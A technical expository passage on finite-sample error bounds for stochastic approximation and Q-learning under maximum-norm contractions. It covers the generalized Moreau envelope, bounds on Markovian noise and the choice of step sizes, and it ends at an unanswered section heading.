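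| Measure of error | Average rise, noise ±0.01 | Average rise, noise ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared maximum norm | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Half the squared Euclidean norm | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| Smoothed maximum norm (defined below) | 0.00026 | 0.0000026 |

The noise in an update is proportional to α. In the first row of the table, its effect is therefore of order α, like the drift, so reducing the step size does not make the effect smaller relative to the drift.

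The property that rules this out is smoothness. A convex, differentiable function g is L-smooth in a given norm if, for all x and y,

g(y) ≤ g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

With an L-smooth Lyapunov function, noise with mean zero cancels in expectation from the inner product in the smoothness bound and contributes only through its square. The squared maximum norm has a kink wherever two entries tie for the largest absolute value, so it is not L-smooth for any L. In the journal version of their Lyapunov paper, Chen and colleagues call the lack of a suitable smooth function a fundamental open problem, and trace it to a remark in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 textbook that it was unclear whether one could be defined.

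### The generalized Moreau envelope

Chen and colleagues' Lyapunov function is

M(x) = min over u of { ½‖u‖_c² + (1/2θ)‖x − u‖_p² }.

Here ‖·‖_c is the norm in which F̄ contracts, ‖x‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |x_i|^p, with p ≥ 2, and θ is a positive number. The formula splits the error x into u and x − u and measures each in a different norm. When θ is small, x − u is weighted heavily, so u stays close to x and M is close to ½‖x‖_c². A larger θ makes M smoother but further from ½‖x‖_c². With p = 2, M is the Moreau envelope, a standard optimization tool from the 1960s. The envelope is called generalized when other smooth functions are allowed in place of the squared Euclidean norm.

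With the maximum norm and p = 2, the minimizing u clips the largest entries of x. For θ = 0.1, the error (1, 0.414) gives u = (0.909, 0.414), and M is 0.455 instead of 0.5. The gradient of M is (x − u)/θ = (0.909, 0). Its inner product with the expected step (−0.1, 0.486) is −0.091, so M decreases at this point even though the squared Euclidean error increases. When the two entries are nearly equal, the formula clips both to the same level, which smooths the kink in the maximum norm. The last row of the table above uses the same p and θ.

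The proof uses three properties of M.

M is convex and (p−1)/θ-smooth in the p-norm. To show smoothness, let u attain the minimum in M(x). The same u may not attain the minimum for another point y, so M(y) is at most ½‖u‖_c² + (1/2θ)‖y − u‖_p². This upper bound equals M at y = x, and it is (p−1)/θ-smooth in y because ½‖·‖_p² is (p−1)-smooth.

M is half the square of a norm ‖·‖_m, so M(x) = ½‖x‖_m². Doubling x doubles the best u and multiplies M by four, as a squared norm requires. The triangle inequality holds because adding the best splits of two vectors gives a possible split of their sum.

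**Closeness.** Suppose a‖x‖_p ≤ ‖x‖_c ≤ b‖x‖_p for every x. Then

√(1 + θa²) ‖x‖_m ≤ ‖x‖_c ≤ √(1 + θb²) ‖x‖_m.

The left-hand inequality follows from restricting u to multiples of x, which leaves a quadratic in one variable to minimize. The right-hand one follows from replacing ‖x − u‖_p with its lower bound |‖x‖_c − ‖u‖_c|/b, which leaves another such quadratic. Both factors approach 1 as θ shrinks.

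### The negative drift

These properties let the Euclidean argument go through almost unchanged. Smoothness replaces the exact expansion of the square and leaves the expected step's contribution, α⟨∇M(Δ_k), F̄(x_k) − x_k⟩. Adding and subtracting x* splits the inner product into

⟨∇M(Δ_k), F̄(x_k) − F̄(x*)⟩ − ⟨∇M(Δ_k), Δ_k⟩.

Because M is half a squared norm, the second inner product is exactly ‖Δ_k‖_m² = 2M(Δ_k), and the first is at most ‖Δ_k‖_m ‖F̄(x_k) − F̄(x*)‖_m. But F̄ contracts in ‖·‖_c, not in ‖·‖_m. The proof therefore converts to ‖·‖_c, applies the contraction and converts back:

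‖F̄(x_k) − F̄(x*)‖_m ≤ β √φ₁ ‖Δ_k‖_m, where φ₁ = (1 + θb²)/(1 + θa²).

The factor √φ₁ is the cost of the two conversions. Combining the pieces gives

⟨∇M(Δ_k), F̄(x_k) − x_k⟩ ≤ −2φ₂ M(Δ_k), where φ₂ = 1 − β√φ₁.

The drift is negative as long as φ₂ is positive, which holds for small enough θ because φ₁ tends to 1 as θ tends to 0. For the two states above, with θ = 0.1 and p = 2, φ₁ is 1.048 and φ₂ is 0.079. Smoothing the maximum norm therefore reduces the drift by about a fifth from the 0.1 expected from the contraction alone.

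### Choosing p and θ

A small θ preserves the drift but makes M less smooth, which amplifies the noise. The constant that multiplies the noise in the final bound is

φ₃ = 114(p − 1)(1 + θb²)/(θa²).

Of the 114, bounding the effect of dependent samples accounts for 112. For the maximum norm, b = 1 and a = d^(−1/p), where d is the number of table entries, so φ₃ depends on p through (p − 1)d^(2/p). With p = 2 this quantity equals d. With a very large p, the factor d^(2/p) is close to 1 but p − 1 is large. Chen and colleagues take p = 2 log d, using the natural logarithm, which makes d^(2/p) equal to e ≈ 2.718 and the whole quantity less than 2e log d. For a table with a million entries, it is 72 instead of a million. (The choice needs d ≥ 3, since p must be at least 2.)

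This reduction is the reason for generalizing the envelope. Later work by Zhang and Xie and *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (2024) both use the ordinary envelope with p = 2 to study the long-run distribution of the estimates. With that choice, the same calculation would give a factor of d instead of log d for a maximum-norm contraction.

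For θ, Chen and colleagues choose ((1 + β)/2β)² − 1, so that √(1 + θ) = (1 + β)/2β. Since φ₁ is at most 1 + θ,

φ₂ ≥ 1 − β(1 + β)/2β = (1 − β)/2,

and at least half of the contraction survives the smoothing. When β is near 1, this θ is close to 1 − β. The smoothness constant (p−1)/θ therefore grows like log(d)/(1 − β), and so does φ₃.

The table compares the resulting constants with those for a Euclidean contraction, where p = 2 and θ = 1. Its last column uses the two-state Q-learning example, with four Q-table entries and β = 0.975.

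| Constant | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm | Two-state Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁, distortion from smoothing | 1 | at most 3 | 1.016 |
| φ₂, drift | 1 − β | at least (1 − β)/2 | 0.017 |
| φ₃, noise | 228 | at most 456e log(d)/(1 − β) | about 21,800 |

Even with four entries, φ₃ is nearly a hundred times its Euclidean value. Most of the increase comes from 1/(1 − β), which is 40 here. The dimension matters much less, since going from four entries to a million multiplies log d by only ten. In asynchronous Q-learning, 1 − β equals p_min(1 − γ), so rarely visited pairs and long horizons both make the increase from smoothing larger.

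The function ½‖x‖_p² also works, without the envelope. For any x, ‖x‖_p is between ‖x‖ and d^(1/p)‖x‖. If p = 2 log(d)/(1 − β), each application of F̄ therefore multiplies the p-norm distance to x* by at most βe^((1−β)/2), which is less than 1. This gives the function negative drift, and its smoothness constant p − 1 is again of order log(d)/(1 − β). The envelope, however, works for any contraction norm, including norms that no p-norm approximates well.

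### Results for noise without memory

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2020) brought the envelope into this line of work a year before the Lyapunov paper. It covers a simpler case, in which the only noise is the martingale term w_k, as in synchronous Q-learning. The noise may grow with the estimate, as long as its mean square is at most A + B‖x_k‖² for some constants A and B. Earlier finite-sample results required either a fixed bound on the noise or a Euclidean contraction.

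The theorem gives geometric convergence to a floor proportional to α for a constant step size, and a mean-square error of order 1/k for suitably scaled steps of order 1/k. For synchronous Q-learning with S states and A actions, the constant-step floor is

(1 + 2‖Q*‖²) · 256e log(SA) α/(1 − γ)².

Beck and Srikant's earlier bounds for constant step sizes, from 2012 and 2013, had (SA)² where this one has log(SA).

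The floor is an extremely loose estimate of the actual error. In the two-state example, the largest step size the theorem permits is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the floor there is 48, compared with a squared error of 60 for a table of zeros. A direct calculation near Q* gives actual fluctuations of about 0.001, or 10⁻⁶ when squared. Much of the discrepancy comes from the noise assumption. The proof allows a mean-square noise of 8 + 8‖Q‖², which is 488 at Q*, whereas the actual noise there is ±0.225 in each entry, or 0.05 when squared.

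Chen and colleagues also argued that no general theorem of this kind can avoid the log d factor. In their example, F̄ maps every vector to zero, each w_k is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and α_k = 1/(k+1). The estimate x_k is then the average of k noise vectors, so each of its d entries is normal with variance 1/k. The largest entry has an expected square of order log(d)/k.

Normal noise weakens this argument slightly, because the maximum norm of a single noise vector already grows with d, and the theorem's constant A grows with it. Random signs avoid this problem: if every entry of w_k is +1 or −1 with equal probability, each noise vector has norm exactly 1, but the expected squared maximum of the average is still of order log(d)/k once k is much larger than log d. The logarithm is therefore necessary for bounding all d entries at once. Because the example has β = 0,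 it cannot show whether the extra factor of 1/(1 − β) is also necessary.

### A route without a Lyapunov function

In *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, Wainwright (2019) had already obtained a logarithmic dependence on SA for synchronous Q-learning without constructing a smooth function. His analysis separates the noise from the contraction. Let T̂_k be the sampled Bellman operator at iteration k, which uses one random next state for each state-action pair, and define the effective noise as W_k = T̂_k(Q*) − Q*. This is the error in the sampled targets when the table equals Q*. It has mean zero, and because it does not depend on the current table, its values at different iterations are independent.

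Now let P_k be a running average of this noise, with P_{k+1} = (1 − α_k)P_k + α_k W_k and a starting value of zero. Subtracting P_k from the error cancels the effective noise completely:

Δ_{k+1} − P_{k+1} = (1 − α_k)(Δ_k − P_k) + α_k( T̂_k(Q_k) − T̂_k(Q*) ).

Each sampled operator contracts by γ in the maximum norm, so the last bracket is at most γ‖Δ_k‖, which is at most γ‖Δ_k − P_k‖ + γ‖P_k‖. Therefore

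‖Δ_{k+1} − P_{k+1}‖ ≤ (1 − (1 − γ)α_k)‖Δ_k − P_k‖ + γα_k‖P_k‖.

Only the size of P_k is still unknown, and P_k is a weighted average of independent vectors, which standard probability inequalities can bound.

Wainwright states the result for general cones, which are sets of vectors that define an ordering. For Q-learning, the ordering compares two tables entry by entry. He also assumes that the operators are monotone, meaning that raising entries of the input never lowers entries of the output. Together these assumptions give upper and lower bounds on each entry of the error, but the norm inequality above needs only the contraction and holds for any noise. Wainwright uses the boundedness of the noise later, to bound P_k.

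Because W_k is the noise at Q*, the resulting bound adapts to the problem. With step sizes 1/(1 + (1−γ)k), the leading term in the number of iterations for an expected error of ε is

σ²/((1 − γ)³ε²),

up to constants and logarithms, where σ is the largest standard deviation of any entry of W_k. With rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be of order 1/(1 − γ), and the worst case is 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²). The bound of Chen and colleagues has the same worst case, but it uses ‖Q*‖² where Wainwright's uses σ². In the two-state example, σ is 0.225, so the leading term is about 50/ε² instead of the worst-case 100,000/ε².

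Wainwright tested the predicted dependence on the horizon in a five-state problem where σ² grows like 1/(1 − γ), so the predicted number of iterations grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴. He averaged 1,000 runs for each discount factor from 0.60 to 0.90. The fitted exponents were 4.03 for the step sizes above and 4.07 for steps of 1/k^0.75, both consistent with 4. He also described a problem in which the bound is too pessimistic. From its root state, the learner moves with equal probability to one of two states it can never leave, with rewards of 1 and −1. The noise at the root is as large as possible, but it never feeds back into other estimates, and the predicted 1/(1 − γ)⁵ growth does not appear in practice.

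The method's main requirement is that every sampled operator contracts, whereas the Lyapunov approach needs only the average operator to contract. Synchronous Q-learning meets the stronger requirement. On a single trajectory, however, the sampled operator leaves every unvisited entry unchanged, so its factor in the maximum norm is 1 and the inequality above no longer guarantees that the error shrinks. Wainwright notes that synchronous bounds can still yield asynchronous ones through the cover time, the number of steps the learner needs to visit every state-action pair. V-trace can fail the requirement even with a simulator, because a large importance ratio can make a single sampled update magnify the error.

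## How does the proof handle samples that depend on one another?

On a single trajectory, the Markovian noise can push the estimate away from x* on average, and the negative drift of the generalized Moreau envelope M has to outweigh this push. Chen and colleagues bound the push by replacing x_k with an estimate from a few steps earlier, old enough to contain almost no information about Y_k.

### Four terms

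With the error Δ_k = x_k − x* and a constant step size α as before, the smoothness of M gives

M(Δ_{k+1}) ≤ M(Δ_k) + T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄,

with the following terms.

| Term | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | α⟨∇M(Δ_k), F̄(x_k) − x_k⟩ | Expected step |
| T₂ | α⟨∇M(Δ_k), w_k⟩ | Martingale noise |
| T₃ | α⟨∇M(Δ_k), F(x_k, Y_k) − F̄(x_k)⟩ | Markovian noise |
| T₄ | ((p−1)α²/2θ) ‖F(x_k, Y_k) − x_k + w_k‖_p² | Second-order error |

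(The journal version of Chen and colleagues' paper swaps the labels T₂ and T₃.)

The drift inequality bounds T₁ by −2φ₂αM(Δ_k). The martingale term T₂ has mean zero given the past because w_k does. The vector inside the norm in T₄ grows at most linearly with the estimate, so T₄ is at most α² times the sum of a constant and a constant multiple of M(Δ_k). For a small step size, this is negligible compared with the drift, which is of order α.

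T₃ has only one factor of α in front, like the drift. The proof has to find another small factor in its mean.

### Why the Markovian term does not average to zero

A recursion with a single number shows how large T₃ is. Let Y_k be a signal that equals +1 or −1 and switches sign on one step in twenty, and let

x_{k+1} = x_k + α(Y_k − x_k).

The learner is estimating the signal's long-run average, which is 0. Here F(x, y) = y, F̄ is zero everywhere, and with M(x) = ½x² the Markovian term is αx_kY_k. The estimate x_k is a weighted average of past signs, and Y_k usually has the same sign as the last few samples. The two are therefore positively correlated, and the noise tends to push x_k further from 0.

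The correlation between signs j steps apart is 0.9ʲ, and summing over the past gives a long-run mean for T₃ of

α² · 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9α).

For α = 0.001, this is 8.9α². The second-order term T₄ averages about 0.5α², so the dependence between samples accounts for nearly all the noise. The long-run mean-square error is 0.0094, compared with 0.0005 for independent signs.

The extra factor of α appears because each past sign contributes only a fraction α to the estimate. The factor of about 9 measures how long the signal's sign stays correlated with its past values. A general proof has to produce the same two factors without an explicit formula for x_k.

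### Looking back t_α steps

Let t be the mixing time t_α for precision α. Chen and colleagues write T₃ as α(T₃₁ + T₃₂ + T₃₃), where

T₃₁ = ⟨∇M(Δ_k) − ∇M(Δ_{k−t}), F(x_k, Y_k) − F̄(x_k)⟩,

T₃₂ = ⟨∇M(Δ_{k−t}), F(x_k, Y_k) − F(x_{k−t}, Y_k) + F̄(x_{k−t}) − F̄(x_k)⟩,

T₃₃ = ⟨∇M(Δ_{k−t}), F(x_{k−t}, Y_k) − F̄(x_{k−t})⟩.

The last term is the original inner product with the older estimate in place of x_k. The other two terms are the errors that this replacement introduces in the gradient and in the noise.

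The replacement errors are small if the estimate moves little in t steps. By the Lipschitz and noise assumptions, one step moves it by at most α(A‖x‖_c + B). Here A = A₁ + A₂ + 1 combines the growth constants of F and w_k, and B = B₁ + B₂ combines their bounds at the zero table. The quantity ‖x‖_c + B/A therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + αA per step. If αt ≤ 1/(4A), it grows by a factor of at most 3/2 over the whole window, so no step inside the window is much longer than the first one could be. Adding up the steps gives

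‖x_k − x_{k−t}‖_c ≤ 2αt(A‖x_{k−t}‖_c + B).

The recursion requires a bound in terms of the current estimate x_k. The same inequality holds with x_k on the right-hand side if we replace the constant 2 with 4.

This bound on the movement controls T₃₁ because the gradient of a smooth function changes in proportion to the distance moved, and it controls T₃₂ because F and F̄ are Lipschitz. Both terms are therefore of order αt.

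Bounding T₃₃ relies on the chain's mixing. Given the older estimate x_{k−t} and Y_{k−t}, the only randomness left in T₃₃ is in Y_k. Because the chain has mixed for t steps since Y_{k−t}, the conditional probabilities of the possible values of Y_k differ from the stationary ones by at most 2α in total. The conditional mean of F(x_{k−t}, Y_k) is therefore within 2α(A₁‖x_{k−t}‖_c + B₁) of F̄(x_{k−t}), so the mean of T₃₃ is of order α.

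A longer window would make T₃₃ smaller, but the estimate could change more over it. Setting the mixing precision equal to α keeps T₃₃ at no larger an order than the other two terms, and adds only a logarithmic factor because t_α grows like log(1/α). In the one-number recursion with α = 0.001, t_α is 59. Over 59 steps the correlation between signs falls to 0.9⁵⁹, or 0.2%, so the older estimate is almost uncorrelated with the current sign.

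The four error bounds add up to the 114 in the noise constant φ₃.

| Piece | What keeps it small | Share of the 114 |
|---|---|---|
| T₃₁ | Smooth M, small movement | 16 |
| T₃₂ | Lipschitz F and F̄, small movement | 64 |
| T₃₃ | Mixing | 32 |
| T₄ | Factor α² | 2 |

### The one-step inequality

Adding the bounds and taking expectations gives, for every k ≥ t_α,

E[M(Δ_{k+1})] ≤ (1 − 2φ₂α + φ₃A²α²t_α) E[M(Δ_k)] + φ₃α²t_α(A‖x*‖_c + B)² / (2(1 + θb²)).

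This has the form that the drift method requires, except that the noise is of order α²t_α instead of α². The difference is harmless for small steps because αt_α tends to zero as α does. If αt_α is also at most φ₂/(φ₃A²), the positive correction in the first bracket cancels at most half of the drift, so the bracket is at most 1 − φ₂α. With a shrinking step size, the sum of the last t step sizes replaces αt_α.

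The inequality applies from step t_α onward because no estimate is old enough before then. During those first steps, only the movement bound limits how much the error can grow.

In the two-state Q-learning example, transitions two steps apart are independent, so t_α is 2 for every step size below 1/2. T₃₃ then has mean exactly zero, and all the remaining error comes from the movement of the table over two steps. With A = 3, B = 1 and the constants computed earlier, the inequality becomes approximately

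E[M(Δ_{k+1})] ≤ (1 − 0.0343α + 393,000α²) E[M(Δ_k)] + 12,500,000α².

For α = 10⁻⁸, it guarantees that the expected value of M falls as long as that value is above 4.1, which corresponds to a maximum-norm error of about 2.9. A table of zeros starts at about 29.5.

If the learner drew each transition independently, T₃ would have mean zero and the last coefficient would be about 110,000, smaller by a factor of 114. The actual effect of dependence in this example is much smaller than this factor suggests. If the table equals Q* at some step, the movement bound allows it to move by 97α in the next two steps, but it moves by at most 0.45α because the targets are off by only 0.225. The proof bounds each factor of T₃ separately by its largest possible size, so it does not use the fact that the noise at Q* has mean zero given the past. It does establish the order α²t_α, which matches the one-number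 recursion up to the logarithm in t_α.

### From linear to nonlinear recursions

Chen and colleagues trace this conditioning argument to the 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who used it to show that linear recursions with Markovian noise converge in the limit. In 2019, Srikant and Ying used it more explicitly to obtain finite-time bounds for linear recursions, including TD learning. Later work extended it to nonlinear recursions under a strong monotonicity condition, under which the squared Euclidean error falls along the expected step. Q-learning's averaged operator does not generally meet this condition, as the example with a rising Euclidean error showed.

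For a linear recursion, F(x, y) is a matrix times x plus a vector, where the matrix and vector both depend on y, so only their averages need to converge. In the nonlinear case, each estimate x gives a different function of y, and the average of every such function must converge. The total-variation distance controls all these averages at once because it bounds the change in every event's probability.

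The maximum norm adds a difficulty in T₃₁. The gradient of half the squared maximum norm is (1, 0) at the error (1, 0.999) and (0, 1) at (0.999, 1), so it can jump even when the estimate has hardly moved. M is smooth, so its gradient cannot jump this way, and the proof can use the older gradient in place of the current one.

### The Poisson equation

Instead of looking back, a proof can split the Markovian noise exactly into a martingale term and differences that nearly cancel over time. This method has long been standard in proofs of asymptotic convergence. *Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise* (Haque and Maguluri, 2024) uses it to obtain finite-sample bounds for nonlinear recursions.

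For a fixed estimate x, the Poisson equation asks for a function V_x of the chain's state that satisfies

V_x(y) = F(x, y) − F̄(x) + E[V_x(Y₁) | Y₀ = y].

If the chain mixes, one solution V(y) is the expected sum of the noise over all steps when the chain starts in y. For the signal that switches between 1 and −1 with probability 1/20 at each step, this sum is y(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), so V(1) = 10 and V(−1) = −10.

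Rearranging the equation splits the noise at step k into two parts:

F(x_k, Y_k) − F̄(x_k) = { V(Y_{k+1}) − E[V(Y_{k+1}) | Y_k] } + { V(Y_k) − V(Y_{k+1}) },

where V stands for V_{x_k}. The part in the first braces has mean zero given the past, so it drops out just as T₂ did. Suppose the signal is now +1. If it stays there, the two parts are 1 and 0. If it switches, they are −19 and 20. They add up to 1 either way, and the first part averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

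The second part would telescope if nothing else changed: in a sum over many steps, each V(Y_{k+1}) would cancel against the next term. In the proof it appears in an inner product with ∇M(Δ_k), which changes from step to step, as does V_{x_k}. Haque and Maguluri therefore define d_k = ⟨∇M(Δ_k), V_{x_k}(Y_k)⟩ and write this part's contribution as

α(d_k − d_{k+1}) + α⟨∇M(Δ_{k+1}) − ∇M(Δ_k), V_{x_k}(Y_{k+1})⟩ + α⟨∇M(Δ_{k+1}), V_{x_{k+1}}(Y_{k+1}) − V_{x_k}(Y_{k+1})⟩.

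Each of the two inner products contains the change over a single step, which is of order α, so both are of order α². The differences d_k − d_{k+1} do not cancel exactly across steps, because the recursion discounts older terms by a factor of about 1 − cα per step, for some constant c, but the remainder is also of order α². This is equivalent to tracking the corrected quantity M(Δ_k) + αd_k, which satisfies a drift inequality with noise of order α² and no mixing time.

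In the one-number recursion, V does not depend on x, so the only remainder is 10α²Y_{k+1}(Y_k − x_k). Its long-run mean equals the T₃ computed earlier. The look-back window, by contrast, keeps growing as the step size shrinks.

| Step size α | Mean of T₃ divided by α² | Look-back window t_α | Largest value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.26 | 38 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 8.92 | 59 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 8.99 | 81 | 10 |

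Haque and Maguluri's bounds for finite chains therefore have no logarithmic factor. With a constant step size, the error floor is proportional to α instead of αt_α, and with suitable step sizes of order 1/k, the mean-square error is of order 1/k instead of log(k)/k.

The method does not require the chain to mix, either. *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions* (Chandak, Haque and Bambos, 2025) gives a solution to the Poisson equation for any finite irreducible chain. The solution, V_x(y), is the expected sum of the noise from y until the chain next enters a fixed reference state. For example, a signal that switches sign at every step never mixes, but its Poisson equation has the solution V(y) = y/2. Haque and Maguluri's bound for Q-learning therefore needs an irreducible chain and a behavior policy that tries every action, but not aperiodicity.

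The size of V now takes the place of the mixing time, and the bound on V can be large. For Q-learning, Haque and Maguluri move the variation in next states into the martingale noise, so that only the choice of state–action pair is Markovian. That part of the noise vanishes at Q*, a fact the look-back proof does not use. Away from Q*, their bound on how fast V_x changes with x is four times the largest expected time to reach a reference pair. In the two-state example, successive pairs are independent, and V_x is the noise plus a constant. But reaching a given pair takes four steps on average, so the bound is 16. With a thousand equally likely, independent pairs, the bound would be 4,000, although the chain of pairs would mix in one step.

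### Recent general theorems

Haque and Maguluri designed their theorem to be reusable. If a Lyapunov function works for independent or martingale noise, the theorem gives a bound for Markovian noise, provided the Poisson solution meets certain conditions. For Q-learning, they use Chen and colleagues' envelope unchanged as the Lyapunov function.

They also apply the theorem to a form of stochastic gradient descent that updates blocks of coordinates in a fixed rotation. The index of the current block is a periodic Markov chain, so a proof based on mixing cannot cover it. For smooth, strongly convex functions with noisy gradients, they obtained the first finite-time bounds for this method, with a mean-square error of order 1/k. They note that the bounds depend more strongly on the function's conditioning than they should, and attribute this to the theorem's generality.

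Haque and Maguluri's main extension is to chains with infinitely many states, where the noise may be unbounded. In a queueing system, for instance, the cost can grow with the length of the queue. The look-back proof uses one pair of constants A and B for all values of Y_k and requires a step size small enough for that pair. If the constants grow without limit from state to state, no positive step size is small enough. Haque and Maguluri let the constants depend on the state and require only that the constants' mean squares along the trajectory stay finite. The resulting bound depends on where the chain starts.

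In return, the algorithm must project its estimate back onto a Euclidean ball that contains x* whenever the estimate leaves it, so the user must know roughly how large the solution is. The theorem also assumes that the projection never increases the Lyapunov function. This holds for the squared Euclidean error but can fail for the maximum norm. For example, if x* = (1, 0, …, 0) has 100 entries and the estimate is (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), projecting the estimate onto the unit ball shrinks every entry by about 29%, which raises the maximum-norm error from 0.1 to 0.29.

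Haque and Maguluri apply the unbounded theorem to TD(λ), a version of TD learning that spreads each correction over recently visited states, with linear function approximation and the long-run average reward as the objective. The Lyapunov function is Euclidean, so the projection causes no problem. They obtained the first finite-time bounds for this setting with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, and the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is of order 1/ε². Under an additional moment condition, they also proved that the algorithm converges without the projection onto a ball, but they did not give a rate. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) studies high-probability bounds when the Markovian noise has heavy tails.

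Chandak and colleagues keep the chain finite but allow two coupled recursions instead of one. A fast estimate x_n uses steps α_n, and a slow estimate y_n uses steps β_n that shrink faster. For each fixed y, the fast recursion has a solution x*(y), so its target changes with y. The proof uses a separate Moreau envelope for each recursion and Poisson equations for the noise in both. Earlier finite-time results for nonlinear recursions of this kind had assumed contractions in the Euclidean norm.

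Their bound on the mean-square error of both estimates is of order α_n + β_n²/α_n². The first term comes from noise in the fast recursion, and the second from the moving target. If β_n is of order 1/n, the two terms balance when α_n is of order 1/n^(2/3), and the error is then also of order 1/n^(2/3). If the slow recursion has no noise of its own, both step sizes can be of order 1/n, and the error is then of order 1/n too. These rates hold only from some fixed step onwards. The envelopes use p = 2, so the bound loses the logarithmic dependence on dimension.

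One algorithm with a noiseless slow recursion is a form of Q-learning for minimizing long-run average cost. The fast recursion updates the Q-table one entry at a time, and the slow one adjusts an estimate of the average cost. Chandak and colleagues proved the first bound of order 1/n for an asynchronous algorithm in this setting.

The proof also covers discounted Q-learning with averaging. The slow recursion keeps a running average of the Q-tables that the fast one produces, with steps β_n = β₀/(n+1). Setting β₀ = 1 gives the ordinary average, but the proof requires β₀ ≥ 8, which puts more weight on recent tables. The proof also requires the ratio of slow to fast step sizes to stay below a constant. Using fast steps of order 1/n^(1−ε), for a small ε > 0, removes this condition but slows the convergence rate to 1/n^(1−ε).

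## What error bound results, and how does the step size shape it?

Applying the one-step inequality repeatedly bounds the mean-square error after k steps. The bound is the sum of two terms, one for the remaining initial error and one for the accumulated noise. Larger steps shrink the first term faster but increase the second, so the step sizes determine how fast the bound falls and whether it converges to zero.

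### Constant steps

With a constant step size α small enough for the theorem, iterating the inequality as in the drift method and converting back to the contraction norm gives the first case of the theorem of Chen and colleagues. For every k ≥ t_α,

E‖x_k − x*‖_c² ≤ φ₁c₁(1 − φ₂α)^(k − t_α) + φ₃c₂αt_α/φ₂,

where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the distortion, drift and noise constants of the Moreau envelope, and

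c₁ = (‖x₀ − x*‖_c + ‖x₀‖_c + B/A)², c₂ = (A‖x*‖_c + B)².

The first term decays geometrically. The second is a floor of order αt_α, or roughly α log(1/α), that no number of steps removes.

During the first t_α steps, no estimate is old enough for the look-back argument, so the theorem relies on the movement bound alone. On the A–B chain that rarely switches, this period lasts 163 steps for α = 0.001. Whatever the data, the estimate moves at most ‖x₀‖_c + B/A in this time, so the squared error stays below c₁. In the two-state Q-learning example, c₁ is 65.3 when the table starts at all zeros, slightly above the initial squared error of 60.1.

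The theorem allows αt_α to be at most φ₂/(φ₃A²). At that value, the floor equals (‖x*‖_c + B/A)², which is also c₁ for a learner that starts from zeros. The bound therefore does not guarantee any progress from that start at the largest permitted step size, and is useful only at smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues call the first term the "bias" and the second the "variance", as does much of the literature on stochastic gradient descent. This "bias" vanishes as k grows, but other authors use the word for a permanent error in the long-run mean. Huo and colleagues split the mean-square error into three parts: an optimization error, which comes from the starting point and fades; the variance of the estimate; and the square of the asymptotic bias. The asymptotic bias, called the "offset" below, is the distance from the long-run mean to x*. The floor in the theorem covers the variance and the squared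 offset together.

### Steps that shrink like 1/k

Shrinking the step size over time removes the error floor. Let α_k = α/(k + h), where the shift h keeps the early step sizes small enough for the theorem to apply, and let t_k be the mixing time for precision α_k. The bound holds from iteration K, the first k with k ≥ t_k, and takes one of three forms.

| Value of α | Bound on the mean-square error for k ≥ K | Rate |
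|---|---|---|
| α < 1/φ₂ | φ₁c₁((K+h)/(k+h))^(φ₂α) + 8α²φ₃c₂t_k / [(1−φ₂α)(k+h)^(φ₂α)] | log(k)/k^(φ₂α) |
| α = 1/φ₂ | φ₁c₁(K+h)/(k+h) + 8α²φ₃c₂t_k log(k+h)/(k+h) | log²(k)/k |
| α > 1/φ₂ | φ₁c₁((K+h)/(k+h))^(φ₂α) + 8eα²φ₃c₂t_k / [(φ₂α−1)(k+h)] | log(k)/k |

One logarithm in each rate comes from t_k, which grows like log k.

The exponent φ₂α comes from multiplying the factors 1 − φ₂α/(j+h) over many steps. Noise that enters at step i is of order 1/i², and by step k it has been multiplied by about (i/k)^(φ₂α). When φ₂α exceeds 1, old noise fades faster than 1/k and recent noise dominates. When φ₂α is below 1, noise from the earliest steps dominates and fades at the same rate as the initial error.

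In the two-state example, 1 − β is 0.025, so φ₂ is at least 0.0125 and any α above 80 gives the fast rate, while smaller values of α can make convergence much slower.

| α | Guaranteed exponent φ₂α | Growth in k + h that cuts the first term tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 8 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 40 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 80 | 1 | 10 |

The slowdown occurs in the algorithm as well as in the bound. Suppose a noiseless learner starts from a table of zeros and applies the averaged operator with step sizes 1/(k+1). Each step multiplies the smallest error in the table by at least 1 − 0.025/(k+1), so after a million steps every entry is still more than 4.7 below its correct value. With step sizes 40/(k+40), the largest error after a million steps is about 0.0003. The theorem's threshold is higher than necessary, though. Near Q*, the squared error in the slowest direction decays with exponent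 2(1−β)α, so α > 20 is enough for the 1/k rate. Smoothing the maximum norm can halve this exponent in the bound, and cancelling the noise correction halves it again.

Since φ₂ depends on p_min, a user seldom knows the threshold. Setting α too high loosens the bound much less than setting it too low. The factor α²/(φ₂α − 1) in the noise term is smallest at α = 2/φ₂ and grows only in proportion to α beyond that. However, h must also grow with α, and in the two-state example, α = 80 requires an h of nearly two billion.

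### Steps that shrink more slowly

With α_k = α/(k+h)^ξ and ξ between 0 and 1, the bound for k ≥ K is

φ₁c₁ exp( −(φ₂α/(1−ξ)) [ (k+h)^(1−ξ) − (K+h)^(1−ξ) ] ) + 4φ₃c₂αt_k / (φ₂(k+h)^ξ).

For every α > 0, the first term now falls faster than any power of k, so the rate is log(k)/k^ξ provided h is large enough. Chen and colleagues describe this schedule as slower than a well-tuned 1/k schedule but more robust.

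The value of α still affects how long that rate takes to appear. In the two-state example with α = 1 and ξ = 3/4, the first term of the theorem's bound takes several billion steps to fall tenfold. Under the 1/k schedule with the same α, k + h must grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰ for the same reduction.

### Is the constant-step floor real?

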